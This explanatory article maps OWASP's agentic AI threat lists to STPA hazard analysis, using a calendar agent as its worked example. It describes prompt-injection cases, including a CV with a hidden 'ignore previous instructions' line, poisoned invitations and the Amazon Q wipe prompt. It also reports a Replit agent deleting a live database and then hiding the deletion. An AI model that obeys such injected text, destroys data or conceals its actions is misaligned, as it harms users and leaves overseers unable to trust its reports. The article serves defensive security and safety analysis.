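# Mapping agentic AI threat catalogues to hazard analyses organised by loss

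## Tool-using agents, threat catalogues and hazard analysis

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out. Threat catalogues and hazard analyses both describe what can go wrong with an agent. A threat catalogue is a published, numbered list of ways to attack or subvert a kind of system. A hazard analysis starts with outcomes that people want to prevent and works back to the actions that could cause them. The two cover many of the same problems but organise them differently, so a team using both has to work out for itself which items correspond. This requires some understanding of how an agent acts and how an outsider can influence it.

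### Agents and tool calls

A large language model (LLM) on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent runs the model in a loop. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes each round of this loop as one in which the model plans and decides whether to call a tool, with the result of any call feeding into the next round. A tool is a function that other software makes available to the model, such as a database query, a web search or a command to send a message.

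Their main example is a simple calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts after each edit to a user's calendar. It has three tools: `list_events` lists all events with their details, `update_event` changes the details of one event, and `send_email` sends an email to an address. A fixed script could do some of this work, but a conflict rarely has a single right answer. Resolving one may mean delaying a meeting, cancelling it or finding another slot, and an agent, unlike a script, can negotiate the change by email.

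Suppose the user adds a dentist's appointment that overlaps with a work meeting. The model receives its standing instructions, a notice of the edit and a description of the three tools, all as text. It cannot change the calendar itself, so it produces a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as `update_event` with the meeting and a new start time. As *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes, the framework around the model executes the call, and the result enters the model's next context window (the text available to the model at that step) as an observation. The model then produces another call, perhaps to `send_email`, or stops.

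All the model's information about the calendar therefore arrives as text, in the same stream as its instructions. The model can affect the calendar or other people only through calls that another program could inspect and refuse. Doshi and colleagues build on this second fact by proposing that a component independent of the agent check each call before it runs.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to link AI applications with external systems, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The software that offers the tools is an MCP server, and the agent is its client. For each tool, the server supplies a name, a schema of the expected parameters and usually a description. The client fetches this list and uses it to call the tools. Doshi and colleagues point out that MCP makes it easy for developers to add tools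 that then interact in ways nobody foresaw.

The Model Context Protocol documentation on tools requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, the optional notes on how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call and that sensitive operations have confirmation prompts. The protocol leaves the design of user interaction open, so whether anyone sees a given call before it runs depends on the application's developer. In the current version, announced on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a tool can also request input partway through a call, such as a confirmation or a missing parameter. The server replies with the request, and the client sends the original call again with the answer attached.

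### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model acts on this line as a command, although the developers meant the CV to be treated as data.

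Older software had a similar weakness in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form field. Engineers could remove the cause of that problem because a database engine can keep commands and data separate. David C argues that language models have no comparable separation because they only predict what comes next in a run of text. Developers can lower the success rate of prompt injection by marking some passages as data or training the model to prioritise others, but he doubts that this will ever reduce the rate to zero. He recommends fixed, non-LLM safeguards that limit what the system can do after an injection succeeds.

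An attacker can type an instruction into the conversation (direct injection) or plant it in a web page, email, document or tool result that the agent will fetch while working (indirect injection). Indirect injection matters more for agents because most of what they do is fetch content. It also seems harder to stop. In OpenAI's published tests of GPT-5.6, attacks through chat rarely worked, while attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

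An injection into a plain chatbot yields bad text. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) explains that in an agent, an injection can alter which tool the model selects, what arguments it supplies and how it interprets the results of earlier calls. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on the code-hosting site GitHub in which injected instructions led an agent to read private files and publish their contents in a public contribution. The agent had permission for each step. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) compares this with the classic "confused deputy" problem, where someone without privileges tricks a privileged program into using its authority on their behalf. According to David C, an injection can at worst do whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the calendar agent, that means reading the whole calendar,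 rewriting any event and sending email to anyone.

### Threat modelling and hazard analysis

Security threat modelling is a way to work out how somebody could attack a system. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, including a numbered list of threats to agents. Its *Agentic AI* (2025) describes threat modelling as a structured, repeatable process in which analysts look at the system from an adversary's point of view, identify threats and decide on defences. The guide is for people who build and defend agents, including developers, architects, test engineers and security professionals. Fifteen practitioners take a broader view in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*. They think anyone concerned about a system's privacy, safety or security should do threat modelling, and they reduce it to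 four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did that well enough. They also warn against focusing too much on adversaries. The output is still a list of threats to inform design and testing decisions, and a threat catalogue gives a team a starting point for that list.

Hazard analysis is a safety engineering practice that identifies unacceptable outcomes and what could cause them. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that Doshi and colleagues adapt to agents, is widely used in aviation and autonomous vehicles. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) call these outcomes losses and leave the choice of them to stakeholders, such as users, operators and customers, although management or a regulator may also set the list. A leak of sensitive information can be a loss, just as an injury can. Engineers then look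 for causes, which need not include an attack or even a fault. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was supposed to cut the descent engines on touchdown. The landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it. Although no part had failed, the software registered a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

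Safety specialists have traditionally dealt with losses that well-meaning people cause by accident, and security specialists with losses that hostile people cause on purpose. The two groups tend to work separately and use different vocabularies. This division is awkward for agents, because an accident and an attack can end in the same tool call. Suppose a team learns from a threat catalogue that text in an invitation could steer its calendar agent into emailing private appointments to a stranger. The team's hazard analysis also lists private information reaching the wrong person, which the agent can cause without an attacker. If nobody connects the two items, an engineer may install a filter for malicious text and mark the threat as closed while the accidental route to the same loss stays open. Checking the contents of each outgoing email would help against both, but the team will only see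 this once somebody notices that both items involve a call to `send_email`.

Starting from losses makes sense because a loss counts the same whoever causes it, and a short list of losses is easier to review than a long and growing list of attacks. A team that does this still needs the threat catalogue, because it must work out how an adversary could cause each loss, and few teams will think of everything the catalogue's contributors have already seen or imagined. The catalogue is not enough on its own, because its contributors do not know whose calendar the agent manages, or whether a missed meeting there is a nuisance or a disaster.

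### Crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that records which items in one list correspond to which items in another, and how. Many published tables don't explain how the items correspond. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that people use the words "mapping" and "crosswalk" widely and without consistent definitions. Their own term, "concept crosswalk", is narrower than the definition above and covers tables that mark two items as related without describing the relationship. In their example, a mark links one standard's control on identity governance to NIST's control on account management. A reader cannot tell from the mark whether the two controls are equivalent or only overlap, or whether one is a prerequisite for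 the other. The mark saves the reader a little searching, but the reader still has to study both documents.

Scarfone and colleagues do see a place for bare tables of this sort, which take little effort to make, can serve as a first draft, and suit lists whose items differ in kind and are only weakly related. Attacks on an agent and unsafe actions by that agent do differ in kind, but the relation between them is not always weak, and its nature affects what a team should do. A mark between an attack and a harmful email might mean that the attack causes the agent to send the email, or that the attack disables the confirmation step that would have stopped it, and each case needs a different fix. A crosswalk between threats and hazards therefore needs a style of its own, which Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to create where none of the ready-made styles fits.

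They also ask mappers to write down their assumptions before they begin: who will use the table and why, which types of item it connects, in which direction it runs and how exhaustive it will be. They recommend recording only the strongest direct relationships, because a table that includes every tenuous one loses its value. This advice carries over well to agents, because with enough intermediate steps almost any attack on software can lead to almost any bad outcome.

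### What the worked example assumes

Doshi and colleagues describe the calendar agent in a few lines. A crosswalk needs more detail, because whether a threat applies depends on what the agent reads, what it can do and who can stop it. The worked example keeps the purpose and three tools they gave the agent and adds six assumptions.

The agent reads invitations written by outsiders. `list_events` returns event details, and a stranger who sends an invitation writes some of them. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes attacks on assistants powered by Google's Gemini that begin with an email or a meeting invitation that the assistant later reads.

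The agent reaches its tools through MCP servers, so the software behind the three tools is separate from the agent, and someone other than the agent's developer may maintain it.

The agent also asks the user to confirm some actions. In Doshi and colleagues' sample conversation, it asks before moving a meeting. They suggest that developers might require confirmation for emails to external recipients but not for internal ones, and they caution that people who see too many prompts stop reading them. The user therefore reviews only some of the model's calls, and may approve one without noticing what is wrong with it.

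The other three assumptions are that the agent keeps no memory between sessions, runs no code and works with no other agent. A session is one run of the agent, from the calendar edit to the last notification. OWASP distinguishes short-term memory, which lasts for a session, from long-term memory, which persists, and the calendar agent has only short-term memory. The text of an event can still reach the model again on a later run, because the calendar itself persists. The agent can act only through its three tools, none of which executes a program that the model has written. It neither takes tasks from a coordinating agent nor gives tasks to other agents.

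These restrictions make the agent narrower than many now in use. Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow agent because they considered it difficult to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one, given its wide scope. A crosswalk for the calendar agent therefore holds only under the assumptions made about that agent. If a developer gave it long-term memory or a tool for running code, some threats that now have nothing to act on would apply, and the team would have to go through the table again.

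## What a threat entry says

The threats in the calendar agent's crosswalk come from version 1.1 of OWASP's *Agentic AI* (December 2025), which has a taxonomy of 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17. Each numbered item in such a catalogue is a threat entry. The table summarises each entry, and its last column shows which question leads to that entry in the six-question decision path described below.

| Entry | Name | Gist | Question |
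|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Memory Poisoning | An attacker puts false data into the agent's short-term or long-term memory | 2 |
| T2 | Tool Misuse | An attacker steers the agent into abusing tools it has permission to use | 3 |
| T3 | Privilege Compromise | An attacker exploits badly managed permissions | 3 |
| T4 | Resource Overload | An attacker exhausts computing power, memory or services | 3 |
| T5 | Cascading Hallucination Attacks | Plausible but false output spreads and distorts later decisions | 2 |
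| T6 | Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation | An attacker redirects the agent's goals or planning | 1 |
| T7 | Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors | The agent takes harmful or disallowed actions to reach its objective | 1 |
| T8 | Repudiation & Untraceability | Poor logging leaves nobody able to trace the agent's actions | 1 |
| T9 | Identity Spoofing & Impersonation | An attacker acts under the identity of an agent or user | 4 |
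| T10 | Overwhelming Human in the Loop | An attacker exploits the limits of the people who review the agent's actions | 5 |
| T11 | Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks | An attacker gets malicious code to run where the agent runs code (RCE is remote code execution) | 3 |
| T12 | Agent Communication Poisoning | An attacker puts false information into messages between agents | 6 |
| T13 | Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems | A malicious or compromised agent operates outside normal monitoring | 6 |
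| T14 | Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems | An attacker exploits delegation and trust between agents | 6 |
| T15 | Human Manipulation | An attacker uses the agent to mislead a user who trusts it | 5 |
| T16 | Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse | An attacker exploits flaws in protocols such as MCP | 3 |
| T17 | Supply Chain Compromise | A malicious, vulnerable or outdated component becomes part of the agent | 3 |

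### The parts of an entry

OWASP spreads the material for each entry over several parts of the guide. For T2, Tool Misuse, a summary table gives a short definition and a list of mitigations, such as checking calls before they run, limiting their rate and logging them. A longer description elsewhere compares T2 with Excessive Agency, an item in OWASP's older list for LLM applications, and adds six scenarios. In one, an attacker manipulates a booking system's function call so that it reserves 500 seats instead of one. In another, an attacker gets a customer service agent to chain its tools to extract the records of valuable customers and email them out. The scenarios make a threat easy to picture, but most are a sentence or two long, with no named model or attack text, so they are weak evidence that the threat would succeed against a particular agent.

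Six playbooks give fuller advice, each covering a group of entries with steps for prevention, response and monitoring. The one that covers T2 recommends running tools in isolated environments, granting access to a tool only while the agent needs it, and requiring the user's approval for tool executions that involve financial, medical or administrative functions. The approval rule is hard to apply to some actions. When the calendar agent emails someone about a dentist's appointment, it is performing a scheduling function but also disclosing medical information, so a developer could follow the rule as written and never ask the user about that email.

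The guide ends with example threat models for an office copilot, a smart-home camera system and an agent that processes expense claims. Each threat model lists the entries that seem relevant, with a one-line risk and an example for each.

### The decision path

To help analysts find the relevant entries, OWASP groups them under six questions:

1. Does the agent work out for itself the steps towards its goals?
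2. Does it rely on stored memory to make decisions?
3. Does it act through tools, system commands or external integrations?
4. Does the system use authentication to verify users, tools or services?
5. Does it need human involvement to reach its goals or work properly?
6. Does it depend on several interacting agents?

If the answer to a question is yes, the entries under it are included. The calendar agent chooses its own steps, acts through three tools and asks the user to confirm some actions, so the answer to questions 1, 3 and 5 is yes. The answer to question 4 is probably yes too, since calendar and email services normally check whose account a program is using. The agent works alone, so the answer to question 6 is no, and T12, T13 and T14 are excluded.

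The answer to question 2 is less clear. The calendar agent has short-term memory, which OWASP includes in its definition of T1, but it keeps nothing between sessions. A team that answered no for that reason would set T1 aside without asking whether false data could mislead the agent within a single session.

The path can also lead to threats that don't apply. Answering yes to the question about tools leads to T11, although the calendar agent runs no code. It also leads to T16, which is relevant even though its name suggests a threat that needs two agents. OWASP includes flaws in MCP under T16, and the calendar agent uses MCP to reach its tools. The team has to read each definition before it keeps or discards an entry.

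### How far the list is a list of attacks

Twelve of the 17 entries clearly describe attacks: T1 to T4, T6, T9 to T12, and T14 to T16. In each, someone uses a technique against the agent, its users or its surroundings. T1 is a clear case because its definition includes both the attacker's action and its location: introducing false data into the agent's memory. The other five entries are of different kinds.

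T8 is inadequate logging, which is a missing control. It may have no attacker behind it and is hard to match to a loss. In one of OWASP's scenarios, logging simply fails at an organisation in a regulated industry, so nobody can check whether the agent's decisions complied with the rules.

OWASP defines T7, a kind of agent behaviour, in two incompatible ways. In the summary table, the behaviour arises "without direct malicious input". The longer description begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection or a model's tendency to get round constraints. In one example, a camera agent approves suspicious access requests because it puts users' convenience above security, with no attacker influencing its priorities. In another, an office copilot follows an injected instruction to send data out while giving the user a normal email summary. The two versions need different fixes, so a team that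 links T7 to anything needs to record which definition it is using.

T5 (Cascading Hallucination Attacks) is distinctive because of how an error spreads. An agent generates something inaccurate, and its memory, its tools or other agents then reinforce it. As the name suggests, an attacker plants the false information in T5's scenarios, but OWASP's general discussion also covers errors that the model makes on its own.

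T13 and T17 both describe compromised components. In T13 the component is another agent, and in T17 it may be a model, a library, a tool or part of the build environment. Neither entry specifies how the component became compromised. T17 also includes outdated components, which may be there only because nobody updated them.

OWASP chose to look for threats in a reference architecture, a general diagram of an agent's parts, instead of using an established threat-modelling method. The decision path therefore groups entries by features of the agent, such as memory, tools and human involvement. Most entries describe attacks, but OWASP did not arrange them by attack technique. It did not define or arrange them by loss either. The scenarios include leaked data, lost money and harm to patients, but the same loss appears under several entries.

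### Overlapping entries

The entries also overlap. OWASP's definition of T2 includes agent hijacking, where an agent takes in data that an attacker has manipulated and then carries out unintended actions. The definition of T6 lists agent hijacking as a common approach and refers the reader back to T2. The office copilot, which can read a user's email and calendar much as the calendar agent can, appears under both entries. Under T2, an injected instruction makes the copilot search for sensitive information and send it to the attacker in a calendar invitation. Under T6, instructions already in the user's inbox make the copilot chain its tools to send data out when the user asks for a summary. An analyst given only these two examples would struggle to match them to their entries.

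T2 also overlaps with T1. In the T2 scenario "Tool Misuse or Agent Hijacking via Memory Poisoning", an attacker plants false information in the agent's persistent memory and the agent later acts on it. In a T9 scenario listed as impersonation, an injected prompt makes an agent send malicious emails on a user's behalf. T4, T13 and T14 each include an overload scenario, in which a flood of tasks overwhelms a multi-agent system.

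Much of this overlap arises because one attack can have several stages, and different entries describe different stages. Suppose a stranger's invitation contains a hidden instruction that makes the calendar agent email the user's private appointments to that stranger. The instruction changes what the agent is trying to do (T6), the agent misuses a tool it has permission to use (T2), and the email goes out under the user's name (T9). If the team linked all three entries to the same loss, the three marks would not be evidence of three separate dangers.

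### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP (2025) published a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, on 9 December 2025. It covers the risks that more than 100 contributors judged most critical, numbered ASI01 to ASI10 (ASI stands for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative). The definitions below condense those in *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the initiative's leaders. The last column gives the taxonomy entries with the closest definitions, based on a comparison of wording and not on OWASP's official mapping.

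| Entry | Name | Gist | Closest in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Attackers use text the agent reads to change its goals | T6 |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse & Exploitation | The agent puts legitimate tools to harmful use | T2 |
| ASI03 | Identity & Privilege Abuse | Weak limits on permissions and delegation give an agent too much authority | T3, T9, T14 |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Poisoned or fake tools, prompts, models or servers reach the agent as it runs | T17 |
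| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Crafted input leads the agent to produce or run unsafe code | T11 |
| ASI06 | Memory & Context Poisoning | Attackers plant false information in memory, context or search stores | T1 |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Messages between agents lack protection against tampering | T12, T16 |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One fault or malicious event spreads across linked agents | T5 |
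| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Attackers exploit users' excessive trust in an agent's output | T10, T15 |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | Compromised or misaligned agents depart from their intended purpose | T7, T13 |

The Top 10 mixes kinds of entry in much the same way. ASI07 is largely a missing control, and ASI08 is an effect that can start with an ordinary fault. ASI10 covers both compromised agents and agents that go wrong by themselves, which the taxonomy separates. Resource overload (T4) and missing logs (T8) have no close counterpart in the Top 10. The taxonomy is the better starting point for a crosswalk because it is less selective and makes finer distinctions. The Top 10 is more useful for deciding which entries to look at first.

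OWASP had published no newer edition of either list by early December 2026. In September, OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of its separate Top 10 for LLM applications, with expanded mappings to other lists, including the agentic Top 10. The taxonomy's cross-references still use the LLM list's 2025 numbering. *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, OWASP's most recent agentic release, came out on 10 November and is a guide to building and defending agents, not a new catalogue. OWASP launched the agentic Top 10 at a London summit in December 2025 and has scheduled another there for 9 December 2026, so a team starting a crosswalk now should check for a new edition after that date.

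### Amazon Q and Replit

Two incidents from July 2025 appear in both lists, but under entries that do not correspond to each other. The first involved Amazon Q, a coding agent for the Visual Studio Code editor. According to OWASP, an attacker inserted a prompt into the agent's GitHub repository instructing the agent to wipe the system to a "near-factory state". Amazon unknowingly published the prompt in version 1.84.0, which reached thousands of developers before anyone caught it. The prompt did not execute as intended.

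In the second incident, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database and then produced false output that hid the deletion. Accounts from OWASP contributors differ on what led to this, though neither includes an attacker. In the taxonomy, OWASP reports that the agent hallucinated a fake database and deleted the real one. It blames poor separation between test and production systems, tools that ran without isolation, and unvalidated prompts. Sotiropoulos reports that the agent hallucinated a maintenance task and ran a command that deleted the database.

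The taxonomy uses the Amazon Q and Replit incidents as its only two scenarios for T17, Supply Chain Compromise. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, gives Amazon Q as an example of tool misuse (ASI02) and Replit as an example of rogue agents (ASI10). It illustrates the Top 10's own supply chain entry, ASI04, with a different incident. The same post describes version 1.1 of the taxonomy as a minor update "synchronised with our Top 10".

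The difference causes no problem for Amazon Q because each entry describes one stage of the incident. An attacker compromised a component, and the agent would then have caused the damage by using its tools to delete things. Sotiropoulos and colleagues offer their incidents only as examples, so other entries could also apply.

Classifying the Replit incident under T17 is harder to defend. OWASP's longer description of T17 begins with adversaries who compromise upstream components, which did not happen here. T7 fits much better, since it covers harmful actions without malicious input as well as deceptive behaviour, and ASI10 also seems reasonable. A team that looked up the incident under T17 would find advice to sign its components digitally and monitor its suppliers, neither of which would have prevented the loss of the database. It would also find advice to isolate the agent, which might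 have helped.

A hazard analyst would probably also group the two incidents together, but for another reason. In both, the feared outcome was the destruction of somebody's data, and an agent had enough authority to cause it.

### What a hazard analyst can take from an entry

An entry gives a hazard analyst possible causes to investigate. The calendar agent's team learns from T2 that outside text could lead to a tool call the user never wanted, even if every permission is set correctly. The decision path shows roughly which agents this could happen to, and the mitigations suggest controls.

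The taxonomy's entries have no ratings for severity or likelihood, and OWASP's contributors are developing a scoring standard separately. OWASP deliberately limits the taxonomy to threats that are new with agents or take a new form in them, and refers readers to other lists for general software and model weaknesses. OWASP also writes in one passage that the guide adds no supply chain threat because the LLM list already has one, but T17 is a supply chain threat. That passage is probably left over from an earlier version. A threat's absence from the taxonomy therefore does not show that an agent is safe from it.

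The largest gap in a threat entry is that it doesn't specify which actions would be harmful. Suppose the calendar agent sends one email telling a colleague that a meeting has moved, and another telling a stranger about the dentist's appointment. Both are authorised calls to `send_email`, and nothing in T2 distinguishes them. Whether an email is harmful depends on who receives it, what it contains and what the user wants to keep private. The team has to get that information from the people the agent serves.

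## What a hazard analysis says: losses, hazards and unsafe actions

STPA starts with those people and, as Leveson and Thomas describe it, has four steps. Analysts define the losses and the hazards that lead to them, model what controls each part of the system, find the commands that could cause a hazard, and work out why such a command might occur. They label every result with the earlier result it leads to, so a reader can trace an unsafe command to a hazard and then to a loss.

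Most of the Handbook's worked examples concern aircraft, but the method is not limited to machines. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) mentions a use at Google Maps, where the thing being controlled is a virtual map, which, like a calendar, is "pure data rather than a physical process". According to MIT STAMP Workshop's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025), the standard defines STPA's terms, steps and deliverables, while a companion document covers how to do the analysis.

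### From values to losses

A loss involves something a stakeholder values and is unacceptable to that stakeholder. Analysts describe losses without naming components or causes. "Human error" and "brake failure" don't belong on a list of losses, because each would commit the analysts to one explanation before the analysis begins.

Leveson and Thomas suggest listing the stakeholders, asking what each of them values, and turning each value into a loss. Doshi and colleagues do this for the calendar agent, treating the user as a direct stakeholder and the other people at an event as indirect ones. A user may value privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Attendees may value timely communication, so another loss is a delay in hearing about changes. Doshi and colleagues then look for behaviours that could cause each loss, decide which losses are worth addressing, and write requirements.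 One requirement limits notification emails to essential event details and excludes private information, such as the user's reasons for a change, unless the user explicitly authorises sharing it. The other requires the agent to notify all other attendees promptly whenever it updates an event.

Doshi and colleagues' brief analysis goes from losses to behaviours without a separate list of hazards, and it doesn't check each tool call against the four ways a command can be unsafe in STPA. The table below extends their analysis for the worked example. Its codes and wording do not come from their analysis or any other published one.

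| Code | Statement | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Private information reaches someone not entitled to it | |
| L2 | People miss or lose commitments | |
| H1 | Private detail is available to someone not entitled to it | L1 |
| H2 | The calendar differs from what the user authorised | L2 |
| H3 | Attendees hold outdated details of an event | L2 |
| U1 | The agent calls `send_email` with detail that is private to others | H1 |
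| U2 | The agent calls `update_event` with a time or text that the user did not authorise | H2, and H1 if private text becomes visible to attendees |
| U3 | The agent does not call `send_email` after an update | H3 |
| U4 | The agent calls `send_email` before the update is final | H3 |

In the table, people are *entitled* to the details of events they attend and to anything else the user has chosen to share with them. The user has *authorised* a change if they made it, gave a standing instruction that covers it, or knowingly approved it. Clicking on a prompt that misdescribed the change doesn't count as knowing approval.

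The table also departs from Doshi and colleagues, who treat a late update as a loss to attendees. Here it is a hazard (H3) and the loss is the missed commitment (L2), because late news of a changed meeting usually matters when somebody turns up at the wrong time as a result. If attendees objected to late news in itself, it would be a loss, and the team would have to ask them whether they do. Other stakeholders, such as the company that pays for the agent's computing, might add other losses.

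### Hazards

A hazard is a system state, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment. The system includes whatever the designers have some control over, and the environment is everything else. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is a release of radioactive material, and the loss is the deaths it can cause. Whether a release kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on how close people live to the plant. The engineers can't control the wind and may have had no say in where people live, but they can control the release.

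The calendar agent's environment consists mostly of other people. Suppose the agent emails details of the user's dental appointment to a colleague. H1 is now true, because the colleague can read the details. L1 happens if the colleague reads the email, but not if they delete it unopened. The developer can't undo L1 once it has happened, and could have prevented it only by stopping the agent from sending the email.

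Leveson and Thomas give three criteria for a hazard. It must be a state of the whole system rather than a fault in one component, it must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and it must be something the designers want to prevent. The last criterion excludes anything the system needs to do its job. Being in flight is not a hazard for an aircraft, even though an aircraft in flight could crash. Similarly, the agent's ability to read the calendar and send email is not a hazard, even though every leak by email depends on it. Leveson and Thomas reject the looser definition of a hazard as anything that could lead to an accident, because it would cover almost everything.

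H3 only just meets the last criterion. Attendees inevitably have outdated details for a few seconds between an update and the email about it, so a real analysis would give H3 a time limit. Leveson and Thomas write "TBD seconds" when engineers haven't chosen the limit yet, and a calendar team could do the same.

Once analysts have settled the hazards, they invert each one to get a constraint on the system. H1 becomes a rule that private detail must not be available to anyone not entitled to it. The constraint does not specify how to achieve this, because a team that wrote "install an email filter" at this stage might never consider keeping private events out of the model's context.

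### Control actions and how they become unsafe

The second step produces a control structure, which models the system as a set of feedback loops. In each loop, a controller gives commands, called control actions, to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses control actions using a process model (its beliefs about the state of things) and a control algorithm (its way of making decisions).

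The user controls the calendar agent by giving it instructions and by approving or refusing some of its actions. The agent controls the calendar through `update_event` and influences what attendees know through `send_email`. The agent's process model is the language model's interpretation of the text in its context window. Calls to `list_events` only return information, so they count as feedback. Analysts can disagree about such cases, but Leveson and Thomas point out that a wrong classification does little damage. If an analyst treats a command as feedback, the search for causes in step four should find the same problems.

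The third step looks for unsafe control actions. An unsafe control action is one that, in a particular context and a worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard. The context is essential, because engineers would simply leave out a command that was unsafe in every context. There are four ways for a command to be unsafe:

- The controller doesn't give it when it is needed, as in U3.
- The controller gives it when it shouldn't, or with harmful contents, as in U1 and U2.
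- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, as in U4.
- The controller stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

The last way applies only to continuous commands, such as braking, so it doesn't apply to the calendar agent, whose tool calls have no duration. Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete, but an analyst can still overlook an unsafe action within a category.

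Checking `update_event` against the list reveals an unsafe action missing from the table. The agent might leave a conflict unresolved, so the user misses one of two overlapping events. That leads to L2, but not through any of the three hazards, since the calendar still matches what the user authorised and the attendees' details are still correct. Leveson and Thomas treat an unsafe action with no hazard as a sign that the list of hazards may be incomplete. A full analysis would add a hazard for unresolved conflicts, but the worked example leaves it out to keep the crosswalk small.

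A complete statement of an unsafe control action names the controller, the type of unsafe behaviour, the command, the context and the hazard. For example, U1 is "the agent provides `send_email` containing details to which the recipient is not entitled [H1]". The context has to describe the actual situation, not what the controller believes. "The agent emails the appointment's title because it thinks the title is harmless" combines the unsafe action with one of its causes, so it would exclude the same email when an injected instruction had caused it. For a crosswalk, U1 has to be the same action whether or not an attacker caused it.

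Existing safeguards don't remove an action from the list either, because in the worst case they may fail. U1 stays even if the user has to confirm the email.

Doshi and colleagues turn their two requirements into rules that software can check, which shows what a list like this can add. The privacy rule treats all event details as hidden from non-attendees and requires each `send_email` call to exclude data that the recipient may not see. This would block U1. The notification rule requires one `send_email` to every attendee directly after each `update_event`, which would prevent U3.

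Neither rule fully covers U2 or U4. If the agent writes "moved because of dentist's appointment" in the description of a work meeting, attendees can see the text in their own calendars, but the privacy rule doesn't apply because it covers only email. Or the agent might tell everyone that the meeting will be at three, learn that Bob is busy, move it to four and send a second email. It would have obeyed the notification rule, but for a while the attendees would have had the wrong time. Such gaps are to be expected, since Doshi and colleagues offer the two rules as illustrations. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a fault similar to U4 in LLM tools for hazard analysis, where the tool emails a report with validation errors unresolved.

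### Loss scenarios

The fourth step uses loss scenarios to explain how a hazard could occur. A loss scenario describes what causes an unsafe control action or stops a safe one from having its proper effect.

Doshi and colleagues give an example without an attacker. A user schedules treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that overlaps with a work meeting. The agent asks whether to move the meeting to 3 pm, and the user agrees. The agent then discloses the appointment in its notification email to colleagues. This might be written as a loss scenario in which the agent commits U1 because it does not recognise the appointment's title as private, nothing in the output of `list_events` marks it as private, and the user approved the new time without seeing the email. Leveson and Thomas would class the missing mark as feedback that the controller needs but the design does not provide.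 Doshi and colleagues propose adding confidentiality labels, which MCP servers would have to supply.

A full account of what happened is more useful than a short label such as "model error". Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who list single factors tend to miss how those factors combine. Here the user's approval made the disclosure more likely, because the agent went ahead with the approved change and nobody looked at the message.

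In other scenarios the agent does nothing unsafe. It moves the meeting correctly and calls `send_email` at the right time, but the mail service loses the message, so attendees have outdated details (H3). To find such cases, analysts include in the analysis the parts between the controller and the process, which for the calendar agent are the MCP servers. At this step Leveson and Thomas also consider adversaries, asking whether someone could deliberately cause the same faults in decisions, feedback or commands.

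The number of scenarios can grow quickly. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a coding agent working inside an AI company. The team generated about 250 loss scenarios from only seven control actions with the help of a language model, found them too detailed to work with, and grouped them into a few dozen general patterns. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can see which ones are missing.

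### Unauthorised access and data exfiltration

Security terms often do not fit into just one of these categories. "Unauthorised access" could be a loss, a hazard or a cause, depending on what someone has access to and what has happened since. If a stranger has read the user's appointments, that is L1. If the stranger could read them, perhaps because of a wrong sharing setting, but has not, that is H1. If the stranger can edit the agent's standing instructions, but the calendar is still correct and nothing has leaked, the access is a cause, because it could explain a later U1 or U2.

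Whether an event counts as a loss can depend on the stakeholders. A company that had to report every intrusion to a regulator might consider the intrusion itself unacceptable, which would make it a loss. Classification also depends on which system is being analysed. Carlucci and colleagues list the loss of proprietary information as a loss and an AI system with more permissions than its task requires as a hazard. Calling excessive permissions a hazard is reasonable for a company that sets its agents' permissions and never wants them to be excessive. A stricter analyst might say that they describe one component and should count as a cause. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would plausibly reach different sets of hazards from the same sources, and they see the method's value in making those judgements open to inspection. A team building a crosswalk should therefore record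 why it put a disputed item where it did.

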